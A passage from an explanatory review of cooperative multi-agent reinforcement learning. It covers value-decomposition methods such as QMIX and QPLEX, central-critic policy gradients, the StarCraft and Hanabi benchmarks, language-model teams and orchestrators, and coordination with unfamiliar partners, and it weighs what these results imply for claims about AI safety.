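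Monotonic mixing cannot fit this whole table either. If the partner plays A, an agent should prefer A, which earns 8 instead of −12. If the partner plays B or C, A is the worst choice, earning −12 instead of 0. But each agent's network ranks its actions without information about the partner's current choice, and the mixing network cannot reverse that ranking.

Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, trained QMIX on a version with 12 in the corner instead of 8. QMIX valued every cell in A's row and column at −12, including the best one, so the agents avoided A. The way agents explore contributes to such results. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the loss with each joint action's error weighted by how likely the current policy is to take that action. Once both agents avoid A, they rarely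 play it together, so the error in that cell adds little to the loss.

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues argue in *Weighted QMIX* (2020) that the problem exists even when every joint action has equal weight. Raising the estimate for the best joint action makes the estimates for several others less accurate, and this adds more error than it removes. They give QMIX's best fit for the game above as −12 throughout A's row and column and 0 elsewhere.

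This is not quite right for that game. Their fit has a squared error of 20² = 400, all of it from the best cell. A monotonic fit with 8 for the best cell and −6 for the other eight has a squared error of 8 × 6² = 288, and it leads both agents to play A. Training can still miss this fit because A looks worse on average at first. Once the agents have ranked A last and their estimates have settled, small improvements cannot take them to the better fit. If each agent has a fourth action that works just like B and C, the argument holds without qualification. The lowest possible error is then about 518 if both agents rank A first and about 343 if both rank it last.

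### Repairs to value decomposition

Weighted QMIX makes errors on promising joint actions count for more. It multiplies each squared error by a weight, which is either 1 or a smaller number α. One version gives a weight of 1 only to the joint action that appears best. Another gives it to every joint action that Q_tot currently undervalues. In the four-action game, if every joint action except the best has a weight of 0.1, the lowest possible error is 150 with A ranked last and about 52 with A ranked first, so the fit with the lowest error now leads the team to the payoff of 8.

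Rashid and colleagues prove that, for any table of values, some positive α makes the agents' separate choices optimal under either version. The proof assumes that the algorithm finds the exact minimum over all joint actions. A practical program trains a second, unrestricted value network to estimate which joint actions are promising. Rashid and colleagues found that this second network sometimes made results worse.

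QTRAN chooses actions using a sum of the agents' values, but doesn't require that sum to equal the team's value, which a separate, unrestricted network estimates. After a correction term is added, the sum must match the estimate for the joint action the agents currently prefer, and be at least as high as the estimate for every other joint action. In the three-action game, each agent can value A at 4 and its other actions at 0. The sum is then correctly 8 for the best cell. It is 4 where the payoff is −12, which is far too high but doesn't affect the choice of action, because 8 is still the maximum. Enforcing these conditions exactly would mean checking every joint action, so QTRAN uses penalties instead. Rashid and colleagues report in the longer QMIX paper that these penalties are hard to optimise and that QTRAN does poorly on complex tasks.

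QPLEX splits each agent's value into the value of its best action, Vᵢ, and an advantage Aᵢ. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for the rest. Leaving out some scaling by the state, the joint value is

Q_tot = Σ Vᵢ + Σ λᵢ(**a**) Aᵢ,

where each multiplier λᵢ is positive and can depend on the whole joint action. In the three-action game, let the Vᵢ sum to 8, and let A have an advantage of 0 and the other actions −1. If one agent leaves A, a multiplier of 20 gives 8 − 20 = −12. If both leave it, multipliers of 4 give 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. QPLEX can represent any value function that satisfies IGM, and Amato ranks it among the best-performing CTDE methods. Being able to represent the right answer doesn't guarantee that training finds it, though. In a hunting game that penalises an agent for attacking prey alone, the *Weighted QMIX* experiments found that QPLEX failed while both weighted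 versions of QMIX succeeded.

A more recent proposal drops the constraint. Hu and colleagues let QMIX's mixing weights take any sign and had the agents explore almost greedily, choosing their preferred actions most of the time. This version learned the whole payoff table in the game with 12 in the corner, and both agents chose A. It also beat standard QMIX on harder benchmarks, where the researchers added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states.

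Their experiments support the method better than their theory does. They state a theorem that an exact fit is unstable whenever it leads agents to the wrong joint action, because the loss curves downwards in some direction. But the loss is a weighted sum of squares, so an exact fit has a loss of zero and no nearby point can have a lower one. Why the method works therefore remains an open question.

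### Learning policies directly

Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected, and less likely if it led to a worse one. In an actor-critic method, the actor is an agent's policy and the critic is a network that estimates how much reward will follow. A central critic can use information from the whole team during training. The agents don't need the critic after training, because the actors choose the actions.

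COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, uses the critic to assign credit. It asks how much better the agent's action was than what the agent would have achieved on average, with its teammates' actions held fixed:

Aᵢ = Q(**h**, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | hᵢ) Q(**h**, (a′, **a**₋ᵢ))

The sum runs over every action a′ that agent i could have taken, πᵢ is the probability of each action under the agent's policy, and **a**₋ᵢ denotes the actions its teammates took.

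Suppose a robot carries a crate while its teammate blocks the aisle, and the critic estimates the value of this joint action at 6. The estimate would be 0 if the carrier had stood idle, and 10 if the blocker had moved aside. Each robot picks between its two actions with equal probability. The carrier's average is (6 + 0)/2 = 3, so its advantage is 6 − 3 = +3. The blocker's average is (6 + 10)/2 = 8, so its advantage is 6 − 8 = −2. Training therefore makes carrying more likely and blocking less likely, even though both robots received the same reward.

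MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) also trains the actors with central critics, but it handles continuous actions such as steering angles. It uses the critic's slope to find which small change to an action would raise the estimated reward, then adjusts the actor towards that change. The original algorithm gives each agent its own critic, so it can also train agents with different rewards.

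According to Amato, researchers now rarely use COMA or MADDPG, because newer methods tend to do better. Both methods popularised critics that take only the state as input. These critics can mislead agents that don't observe the state. In a standard test problem, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agents can listen for it before opening one. A state-only critic already receives the tiger's location, so listening doesn't improve its estimate. Agents that learn from it open a door at once, without listening first. A critic that receives the agents' histories as well as the state avoids this bias.

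The most widely used central-critic method is MAPPO, the multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It limits how far a policy can change in one update. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A its advantage. MAPPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the given range with the nearest limit. If ε is 0.2 and a good action had a probability of 0.5, raising it above 0.6 brings no further benefit in that update.

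Giving critics central information helps less than one might expect. Independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent's critic uses only that agent's history, usually does about as well as MAPPO on standard benchmarks. In most implementations, however, the agents share one network, so their training is not fully independent. Amato explains that under mild assumptions, central and local critics lead to the same policy updates on average. A central critic copes better with teammates whose policies are changing, but it makes individual updates noisier and is harder to train for large teams.

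HAPPO, a related method, updates the agents one after another, taking earlier agents' changes into account. If every agent sees the full state, the team's expected reward never falls from one update to the next. The theory guarantees only that the agents reach some Nash equilibrium, which may be far from the best one.

### Teams of language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same methods to language models. In the usual set-up, an agent's observation is its prompt, its action is a complete response, and the task lasts a fixed number of turns. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) still describes the problem as a Dec-POMDP. Each model keeps its own context, the environment combines the responses into a joint action, and the models share a single reward.

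MAGRPO, an early method of this kind, runs the team on the same task several times and compares the scores. If four attempts score 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average is 5, and the best attempt has an advantage of 3 before scaling. Every agent learns from that number. MAGRPO has no central critic. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes such critics as resource-intensive and unstable for language models.

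This simple approach leaves the credit problem unsolved, because a model that contributed nothing to the best attempt receives the same +3 as its teammates. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that MAGRPO doesn't directly address such free-riding, and describes a method that adds a reward based on the Shapley value. This formula from game theory averages what each agent adds over every order in which the team could assemble. For example, suppose one agent alone would score 2, another alone would score 0, and together they score 10. The stronger agent adds 2 if it joins first and 10 if it joins second, so its credit is 6. The other adds 0 or 8, so its credit is 4.

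A language model can also assign the credit. Amato describes a 2025 method, LLM-MCA, in which a language model reads a record of each episode and gives every agent a score for every step. Each agent then learns from its own scores. On several benchmarks, these agents did better than teams trained with QMIX or MAPPO.

Critics remain useful for some language-model tasks. Amato reports a 2026 comparison in which MAGRPO did about as well as methods with critics on short tasks with frequent rewards, while a central critic did considerably better on tasks that were long or had rare rewards. These methods also leave much of the team's organisation to people. *History Matters* (2026) points out that they take as given which agents participate and how their outputs are combined, and proposes also training a delegation policy.

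### One trainer and one reward

Centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) needs a trainer with access to all the agents. With QMIX, for example, the trainer must record what each agent saw and did, and be able to adjust every agent's network. A company can do this with its own agents. Two rival companies would have to give a common trainer access to their agents, which they may not want to do.

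Independent learners don't need a central trainer, but they usually depend on some coordination. Amato notes that the standard methods assume all agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time on data from the same episodes. Without these conditions, any convergence guarantees no longer hold.

All these methods also start from one agreed reward, except MADDPG in its general form, which allows central training with several rewards. The agents then have no single team value to maximise, and the trainer still needs access to all the rewards.

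Credit assignment is only a tool for training, not a way of dividing the reward among the agents. An agent in a common-payoff game gains nothing from a larger Qᵢ or Shapley score, since its aim is still the team's reward. If the scores decided how much each agent's owner was paid, the owners would have reason to exaggerate their agents' contributions and dispute the formula. QMIX and COMA do not address such disputes, which supports claim 1, that a shared payoff removes conflict of interest by assumption. Amato's textbook also leaves out self-interested agents and most questions about AI systems that work at cross purposes or cooperate harmfully.

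The trained agents can act without receiving the reward. Only the training algorithm uses it, so whoever runs the training decides what the team will pursue.

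## Experiments with teams trained together, from StarCraft to language models

The two-step game in which QMIX beats VDN has only two agents with two actions each. Researchers needed a common test to find out whether such differences matter in larger tasks, and most chose battles in the video game StarCraft. These experiments also bear on claim 2, that the difficulties of teams shrink as AI becomes more capable. Theory alone could not settle that claim.

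### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight. The 2019 StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) keeps only the fighting. Every unit in one army has its own learning agent, and the game's built-in script commands the other army. In the longer QMIX paper, Rashid and colleagues describe 14 battles with 2 to 27 learning agents.

An agent sees only its immediate surroundings, though it can see farther than it can shoot. It can't tell a teammate who is out of sight from a dead one, and it can't send messages. At each step it moves, stops or attacks a particular enemy. All the agents receive the same reward, based on damage to the enemy and kills, with a bonus for victory. During training, the algorithm can also use information about every unit on the map.

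Winning takes teamwork. Units do better if they all fire at the same enemy, without wasting shots on one that is about to die anyway. Some have to lead the enemy on a chase while staying out of reach. In a battle called Corridor, six Zealots face 24 Zerglings and must block a narrow passage so that the enemy can't attack from all sides.

Every 10,000 steps, training pauses and the agents play 32 battles without random exploration. The score is the percentage they win, and running out of time counts as a defeat. Rashid and colleagues repeated the training five times and reported medians. The table shows some of their results. The last column gives the scores of a simple script that sends the whole team against the nearest enemy and ignores the limits on sight.

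| Battle | Independent Q-learning | VDN | QMIX | Simple script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 10% | 84% | 97% | 42% |
| 5 Marines v 6 Marines | 49% | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| 2 Colossi v 64 Zerglings | 7% | 21% | 58% | 0% |
| 10 mixed units v 12 (MMM2) | 0% | 1% | 69% | 0% |
| 27 Marines v 30 Marines | 0% | 0% | 49% | 0% |
| 6 Hydralisks v 8 Zealots | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
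| Corridor | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Average of all 14 battles | 31% | 53% | 65% | 19% |

COMA, the policy-gradient method with a counterfactual baseline, averaged 17.5%, slightly less than the script. The ranking varied between battles. In one between two armies of 24 units, independent learners won 99% of the time and QMIX won 85%. Overall, though, the results suggested that a team needs central training and a flexible way of combining its members' values.

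QMIX's advantage in StarCraft had little to do with its ability to represent actions that are worth more together than apart. When Rashid and colleagues plotted the function the mixing network had learned, it was almost linear at nearly every step. They then tested two mixing networks that can represent only weighted sums. The two-layer network came close to the full QMIX, while the single-layer network did worse on two of the three maps, although both can represent exactly the same functions. The second layer apparently made the right weights easier to learn. Access to the full state during training also helped.

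Later work fits this finding. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes the payoff in these battles as nearly monotonic, which leaves little for a less restricted method to improve. The paper's new method won about as often as QMIX on the successor to SMAC.

### Simpler methods catch up

In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested independent PPO (IPPO), which has no central critic. IPPO won 80% of battles on the Corridor map, 60% on the map with six Hydralisks against eight Zealots, and 90% on the map with eight units against nine. QMIX did clearly worse on all three.

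PPO uses clipping to limit how far one update can change a policy. Without clipping, the agents did poorly on all six maps in that experiment, and lowering the learning rate did not make up for it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping suppresses the drastic updates an agent would otherwise make when its teammates change their behaviour.

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, ran a broader comparison on 23 StarCraft maps. They put equal effort into tuning QMIX, IPPO and MAPPO, the version of PPO with a central critic. Both PPO methods did at least as well as QMIX on most maps. The largest gap was in the battle between Hydralisks and Zealots, where MAPPO won 88% of games, IPPO 84% and QMIX 9%. On the map MMM2, all three won between 87% and 91%.

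The same paper reports tests on six football drills in which learning agents try to score against scripted opponents. MAPPO succeeded in 66% to 95% of attempts, depending on the drill, and QMIX in 3% to 16%. Every player in these drills sees the full state of the game, so a central critic has no extra information and MAPPO is the same as IPPO.

A third study cast doubt on the rankings. In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) kept QMIX's basic design but changed settings such as the width of its networks, the number of old battles it learns from and the routine that adjusts its weights. QMIX's win rate rose from 0% to 100% in Corridor, and from 0% to 93% in the battle between Hydralisks and Zealots. In the second battle, 38 of those percentage points came from extending the period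 of frequent random exploration from 100,000 to 500,000 steps, but training collapsed when the period was extended to a million.

They then ran the same search for good settings on several algorithms. On nine hard maps, QMIX won an average of 94.9% of battles, QPLEX 92.5%, VDN 91.2% and Weighted QMIX 90.5%, so relaxing QMIX's restriction did not improve results. On the eight of these maps that also appear in the original QMIX results, QMIX's average lead over VDN shrank from 19 points to 4, and the tuned VDN won 89% of battles, compared with 42% for the original QMIX. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different set-ups, but tuning evidently made more difference than the choice between QMIX and VDN.

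These results give claim 2 some indirect support. PPO is a general method from single-agent learning, and Yu and colleagues point out that it had already helped OpenAI's system for the team game Dota 2 beat the world champions. If general methods work this well for teams, general progress in AI should solve some team problems without specialised research. But claim 2 is about agents with greater general ability, and the StarCraft agents learned each map from scratch and could do nothing else.

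### Winning without looking

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested whether the StarCraft battles were hard in the way team problems are supposed to be. They trained agents that saw neither friends nor enemies and knew only their own identity number and how many steps had passed. Each agent could therefore learn little more than a fixed routine, such as moving north for five steps and then attacking enemy number three.

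On several maps, including the one with 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side, these blind agents won as often as agents with normal sight. On others they did worse but still won many battles. At least one of blind MAPPO and blind QMIX learned a good policy on all but four maps. Ellis and colleagues also hid every feature of the battle and predicted QMIX's team value from the time step alone. The typical error was 5% to 10% of the average value for most of a battle and peaked at about 15%.

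A fixed routine works because each battle begins with the same units in the same places and then unfolds in much the same way. An agent that can predict what will happen doesn't need to observe the battle or work out what its teammates have seen. Private information makes planning for a team much harder than planning for one agent, but it hardly mattered on many of these maps. A high score on them is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm can solve hard team problems.

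SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues' successor to SMAC, draws the units and their starting positions at random before each battle. Blind agents failed on every map. QMIX and MAPPO won roughly half of the battles between equal armies, but very few of those in which 20 units faced 23. IPPO did almost exactly as well as MAPPO, so the central critic again helped little.

Another version makes private information unavoidable. The first agent to spot an enemy can see it for the rest of the battle, but each teammate can see it only with probability p, and the game makes that draw only once. With six agents against five enemies and p = 1, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of the maps. With p = 0, they struggled to reach modest scores, and p = 0.5 was hardly easier. Because the agents can't send messages, they would have to tell each other about enemies through their movements. This matches the theory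 that free communication makes a team's problem much easier, and suggests that agents able to talk would find the task far easier.

Other benchmarks have the same weakness. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined 37 scenarios, including StarCraft maps, the cooking game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi. They trained IPPO and MAPPO agents with and without memory, reasoning that an agent with a partial view should need to remember what it saw earlier. Agents with memory used it to some extent in every scenario, but needed it for high scores in only 43% of them. Only one group of tasks, in which simple particles move around a plane and sometimes exchange signals, required both memory and coordination in every scenario.

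These audits weaken the evidence for claim 2. If a benchmark doesn't contain the difficulties that teams face, rapid progress on it doesn't show that those difficulties are shrinking.

### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that StarCraft and football reward skills that most cooperative work does not need, such as surviving an opponent's attacks. To test teamwork more directly, they compared well-known algorithms on tasks without opponents. In one task, agents search a grid for food that is too heavy for any of them to lift alone, so several must pick it up at the same moment. Many algorithms that had done best on StarCraft or football did worse than standard methods on such tasks.

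Other benchmarks keep StarCraft but change the contest. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the scripted enemy with a second team of learning agents, because a fixed opponent tests only a narrow range of behaviour. *HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds 12 scenarios based on classical Chinese stratagems, which call for timing, manoeuvre and deception, and also tests agents built from language models. In both benchmarks the conflict is between the teams, and the agents within each team still have the same goal.

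Scores on the original maps are still hard to interpret. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards agents for actions that change what their teammates do later, if the change helps the team, and compares this method with QMIX and others. The table shows the scores that four research groups obtained for QMIX on the same three maps. The figures for Hu and colleagues are from their comparison with common tuning.

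| Battle | Rashid and colleagues, 2020 | Yu and colleagues, 2021 | Hu and colleagues, 2021 | Yu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 1% | 84% | 100% | 48% |
| 6 Hydralisks v 8 Zealots | 3% | 9% | 84% | 59% |
| 10 mixed units v 12 (MMM2) | 69% | 88% | 100% | 74% |

On all three maps, the 2026 score for QMIX is well below the best score from 2021. A new algorithm looks better when compared with a weak version of an old one, so a reported improvement may partly reflect how little effort went into the comparison. For example, *GRASP* (2026) reports a win rate of 97% on MMM2, against 72% for MAPPO, but Yu, Velu and their colleagues had achieved 91% with MAPPO on the same map five years earlier. Chance also makes the results harder to compare, since GRASP averaged 78% when eight units faced nine, with a standard deviation of 36 points across only three runs.

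The randomised battles of SMACv2 leave more room for progress. In the *MAGIC* experiments with five Protoss units on each side, QMIX won 37% of battles, MAPPO 48%, and the best method 66.5%. Ellis and colleagues had found QMIX generally at least as good as MAPPO on SMACv2, so the ranking of the two best-known algorithms has varied between studies.

*MASTARS* (November 2026) uses the original maps to study learning from recorded battles, where agents cannot try anything new. Some of its teams win every battle on the easier maps. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains agents on recordings, then tests them on tasks that differ from the training tasks in features such as the number of teammates or the warehouse layout. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls evaluation in this field fragile, because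 a method can look strong because of a particular map, team size or random seed. It advises researchers to report more than the team's total reward.

### Language models with a shared reward

A StarCraft agent starts with no knowledge, whereas a language model can already read instructions, write code and explain a plan before it joins a team. It may still be a poor teammate, because its developers usually trained it to work alone. MAGRPO, the 2025 method that compares several attempts at one task, was among the first to train language models as a team with a common payoff. *History Matters* lists MAGRPO's tasks as writing and coding over several turns.

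Suppose two models have to write a program, one of them a helper function and the other the main function that calls it. Training would go as follows:

1. Each model receives its own prompt and writes a complete response.
2. The environment joins the two pieces of code and runs eight tests. The number of tests passed is the reward for both models. If the task has several turns, the models receive new prompts and revise their work, and the rewards add up.
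3. The trainer runs the whole task four times from the same starting point. The attempts pass 0, 4, 4 and 8 tests.
4. The trainer subtracts the average, 4, from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, about 2.8. The four advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4.
5. Both models become more likely to write what they wrote in the last attempt, and less likely to write what they wrote in the first.

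Amato identifies the update as an older policy-gradient method for decentralised teams. Because both models get the same advantage, the credit problem remains.

Long conversations also make attempts harder to compare, because the attempts begin with the same prompt but by the third turn each model is responding to something different in each one. *MAS-OPD* (2026) points out that ordinary group comparison ignores this, so it may credit a response for an easier situation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* reports that the standard single-agent version of the method is unstable when applied unchanged to several agents, and that scaling the advantages separately for each agent restores convergence.

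Some language-model teams work on one problem without a shared reward. In *MAPoRL* (2025), several models discuss a question over multiple turns, and a verifier scores their answers. Each model has its own reward, which depends on the others' answers as well as its own. The method is a version of multi-agent PPO in which the state is the text of the discussion so far. Researchers had earlier tested multi-agent PPO on StarCraft, where the agents shared a reward.

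### Orchestrators and subagents

Many newer systems put one model in charge. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system in which an orchestrator plans a task, creates subagents while the work is under way, and combines their results. The orchestrator specifies each subagent's role, underlying model, tools and prompt. For example, to compare 50 companies, it might create 50 subagents that work at the same time, each reading one company's accounts, and then write the comparison from their reports.

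Reinforcement learning can train the orchestrator to divide up work. Its possible actions include creating a subagent, giving instructions and finishing the task. It tries different divisions of labour, receives a score for the final result, and becomes more likely to repeat the divisions that scored well. If the subagents stay fixed during training, they are part of the orchestrator's environment, so this is single-agent learning and there is no need to work out which of many learners earned the reward. This credit problem returns if the subagents also learn from the final score.

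The survey of orchestration traces describes training of this kind at Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. The orchestrator in its Kimi K2.5 model, released in 2026, can direct up to 100 subagents, and the one in its successor, K2.6, can direct up to 300. The largest StarCraft team in the original benchmark had 27 agents. These team sizes are not directly comparable, because StarCraft agents must act at every step without communicating, while subagents can often work for a long time on separate parts of a task and report only at the end.

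An orchestrator avoids several of the problems that value decomposition was meant to solve. It can read all the subagents' reports, so private information is less of an obstacle. It can also assign different jobs to identical subagents, which breaks the kind of tie that two self-driving taxis running the same program could not. This supports claim 2, because the orchestrator relies on language models' general ability to plan and communicate. The approach works only where agents can exchange messages with little overhead and wait for an answer.

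### One agent or several

A team of language models usually uses more computation than a single model, so a fair comparison gives both the same amount. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of solving each problem in a set of coding problems, and a team of three that uses three times as much computation solves 75% of them. If the single agent makes three independent attempts at each problem and can test which of them work, it solves 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% on average, which is more than the team solves with the same computation.

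Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, trained language models with a joint reward for quality, speed and low coordination overhead. Their team worked three times as fast as single agents and passed 74.6% of coding tests. Without a figure for the computation used, the speedup does not show that a team is more efficient, because three agents working at the same time can finish in a third of the time without saving any computation.

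One model may also be able to do the work of a team. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes Chain-of-Agents, a method that turns records of successful multi-agent systems into training data for a single model. The model learns to play all the roles itself, and reinforcement learning then improves it.

Whether extra agents help depends on how much of the task can be done in parallel. If twelve documents each take a minute to read, one agent needs twelve minutes. Four agents need three, plus perhaps two to share out the documents and combine their notes. If each document can be understood only after the one before it, four agents still need twelve minutes to read them, plus the two for coordination.

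Central training may matter more for large teams, even though central critics are harder to train there. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and may give only limited hints, and a perfect score is 25. Yu, Velu and their colleagues found that scores fell as the team grew from two players to five. MAPPO dropped from 23.9 to 23.0, VDN from 23.8 to 21.3 and IPPO from 24.0 to 20.8. MAPPO has a central critic and IPPO doesn't, which made almost no difference with two players but added more than two points with five. The central critic also helped in StarCraft's largest team, the 27 Marines, where MAPPO won 94% of battles and IPPO 70%.

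Adding agents does not always make a task harder. In SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues saw no real change in difficulty between teams of 5, 10 and 20 when the enemy army grew to match. An extra Marine can mostly shoot at what is in front of it, whereas an extra Hanabi player adds a hand of cards that its owner can't see, and everyone has to use hints to make up for it.

### Who develops better teams

Claim 3 holds that companies have commercial reasons to solve the problems of teams, so progress doesn't depend on people who work on safety. Rashid and colleagues mention robot swarms and self-driving cars as applications, and Papadopoulos and colleagues list warehouses, air traffic control, logistics, supply chains, and search and rescue. A company or public agency would pay for most of these.

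Companies have also taken part in the research. The QMIX paper has a co-author from Facebook AI Research, the IPPO paper has co-authors from Snap and NVIDIA, and *MAGIC* has one from Microsoft. But universities did much of the work, often with public money. The European Research Council, a British research council and Microsoft helped fund QMIX, and NVIDIA gave equipment. The field therefore advanced without relying on funders concerned with existential safety, though companies might not have produced the same algorithms on their own, or as soon.

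The case for claim 3 is stronger for language models. Moonshot trained its orchestrator for a commercial model, and the orchestration survey also covers Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* notes that systems with one supervisor and several workers match how businesses deploy agents. A company that sells such a system has a direct reason to make the subagents coordinate, because it loses customers if they duplicate each other's work or return contradictory results.

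These companies may have used little of the research on value decomposition. PPO did not come from work on teams, and a trained orchestrator needs no mixing network. If firms can build effective teams without QMIX and its successors, another paper on value decomposition does little to speed up dangerous capabilities, but it also does little to make the systems that firms deploy safer.

Firms have a commercial incentive to look for some failures, but less reason to look for harm to outsiders. A benchmark that measures the team's reward will not reveal such harm.

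### When teammates no longer share a reward

The agents in these common-payoff experiments had nothing to gain by letting a teammate down. In MMM2, a Medivac heals the soldiers who fight beside it. Healthy soldiers do more damage, and under the shared reward the Medivac is rewarded for that damage too. If each unit earned points only for the damage it did itself, the Medivac would get nothing for healing, and a Marine could gain by saving its fire for enemies that others had already weakened. A team that wins 97% of its battles under the shared reward may stop working together if its members train under individual rewards, and the win rate doesn't show whether it would.

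*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) was designed for questions of this kind. It contains twenty games in which players' interests partly conflict, and it ranks algorithms under three types of reward in each game, so researchers can check whether an algorithm's advantage holds when incentives change. It also tests how trained agents respond when a partner cooperates less than expected. Its intended users include AI-safety researchers and policymakers who want to know how an algorithm behaves when others try to exploit it.

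The word "cooperative" can make this limit easy to miss. Nandi and Eliott (2025), in *Cooperation as a Black Box*, warn that observers may mistake coordinated agents in benchmarks such as SMAC for morally aligned ones, when the agents were only trained to maximise a shared reward. People often give up something of their own to help each other, but a StarCraft agent that sacrifices itself to save its teammates has no separate reward to give up, because its only reward is the team's.

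## Experiments with unfamiliar partners and with people

The agents in the StarCraft battles met only teammates they had trained with. A machine that works with people can't train with everyone it will meet. Research on zero-shot coordination addresses this problem, and it has a better claim to being useful for safety than most common-payoff work. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) warn in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* that an agent with rigid habits can be a safety risk if the people around it can't adapt.

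### Why a strong team can fail with a stranger

Most team-learning methods use self-play, in which the agents train only with each other or with copies of themselves. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show the weakness of self-play with a lever game. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they pull the same one. A match on any of nine levers earns 1 point, and a match on the tenth earns 0.9.

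A team that trains by self-play settles on one of the nine better levers and earns 1 every time. Another team, trained separately, may settle on any of the nine. When a player from one team is paired with a player from the other, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Two strangers would do better to pull the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one that stands out. Teams trained by self-play never learn to choose it, because players who train together can earn more with any other lever.

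Self-play has nevertheless produced superhuman players of chess and Go. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain the difference with two small examples. In a zero-sum game, the program plans for the opponent's best reply, which would give it 3 points. A person who replies badly gives it 7. In a common-payoff game, the program picks the branch that leads to 8 points if its partner also chooses well. A person who chooses badly leaves both of them with 1, the worst result in the game. The program therefore gains from an opponent's mistakes but loses from a partner's, especially those it did not plan for.

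### Private codes in Hanabi

Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards, is the main test of coordination with strangers. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team scores a point for each card it plays in the right order. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint that identifies all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. The game ends after three wrong plays, and most researchers then count the score as 0.

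Hints are scarce, so good teams give them extra meanings. For example, "red" might also mean "play your newest card". Many such codes work equally well, and separate training runs produce different ones. Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method called SAD. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 when paired with one another. In one pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

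Other-play prevents many of these codes by using the game's symmetries. Swapping red and blue throughout a game of Hanabi doesn't affect the rules or the scoring. During training, other-play therefore gives each agent its own random relabelling of the colours, so one agent's red may be its partner's blue. A code that depends on a specific colour then fails, and the agents have to find one that works under any relabelling. The numbers aren't relabelled, so hints about them look the same to both agents.

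Self-play maximises the expected team reward J(π₁, π₂) over the policies π₁ and π₂. Other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ. In the lever game, the relabellings shuffle the nine equal levers, so pulling one of them earns only 1/9 on average during training, and the agents learn to pull the 0.9 lever.

In Hanabi, the best version of other-play averaged 22.07 points with strangers and 24.06 with its own partner. Part of the improvement with strangers came from an extra training task, predicting whether a card is playable, which raised the score to 17.65 even without other-play. Other-play's designers must know the game's symmetries in advance, and the method can't rule out arbitrary codes that respect them. For example, one agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are relabelled.

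### Taking hints literally

Off-belief learning (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) limits what agents can infer from each other's actions. An agent interprets past actions as if everyone had chosen them at random, so a hint conveys only its literal content, but it assumes everyone will play well when it plans ahead.

A small game shows the effect. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, but Bob doesn't. Alice can signal to Bob with a lamp at no penalty, take a 5-point team penalty to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can guess which animal it is, for +10 points if right and −10 if wrong, or leave for 0.5 points.

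Agents trained by self-play agree on a code for the lamp and earn 10. But about half of the training runs produce the opposite code, so agents from different runs earn 10 half the time and lose 10 half the time, an average of 0. With off-belief learning, Bob treats the lamp as if Alice had used it at random. A guess would then be worth 0 on average, so Bob would leave, and using the lamp is worth only 0.5 to Alice. Ending the game is worth 1 and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so she removes the barrier. Every Alice trained this way does the same, so agents from different runs also earn 5.

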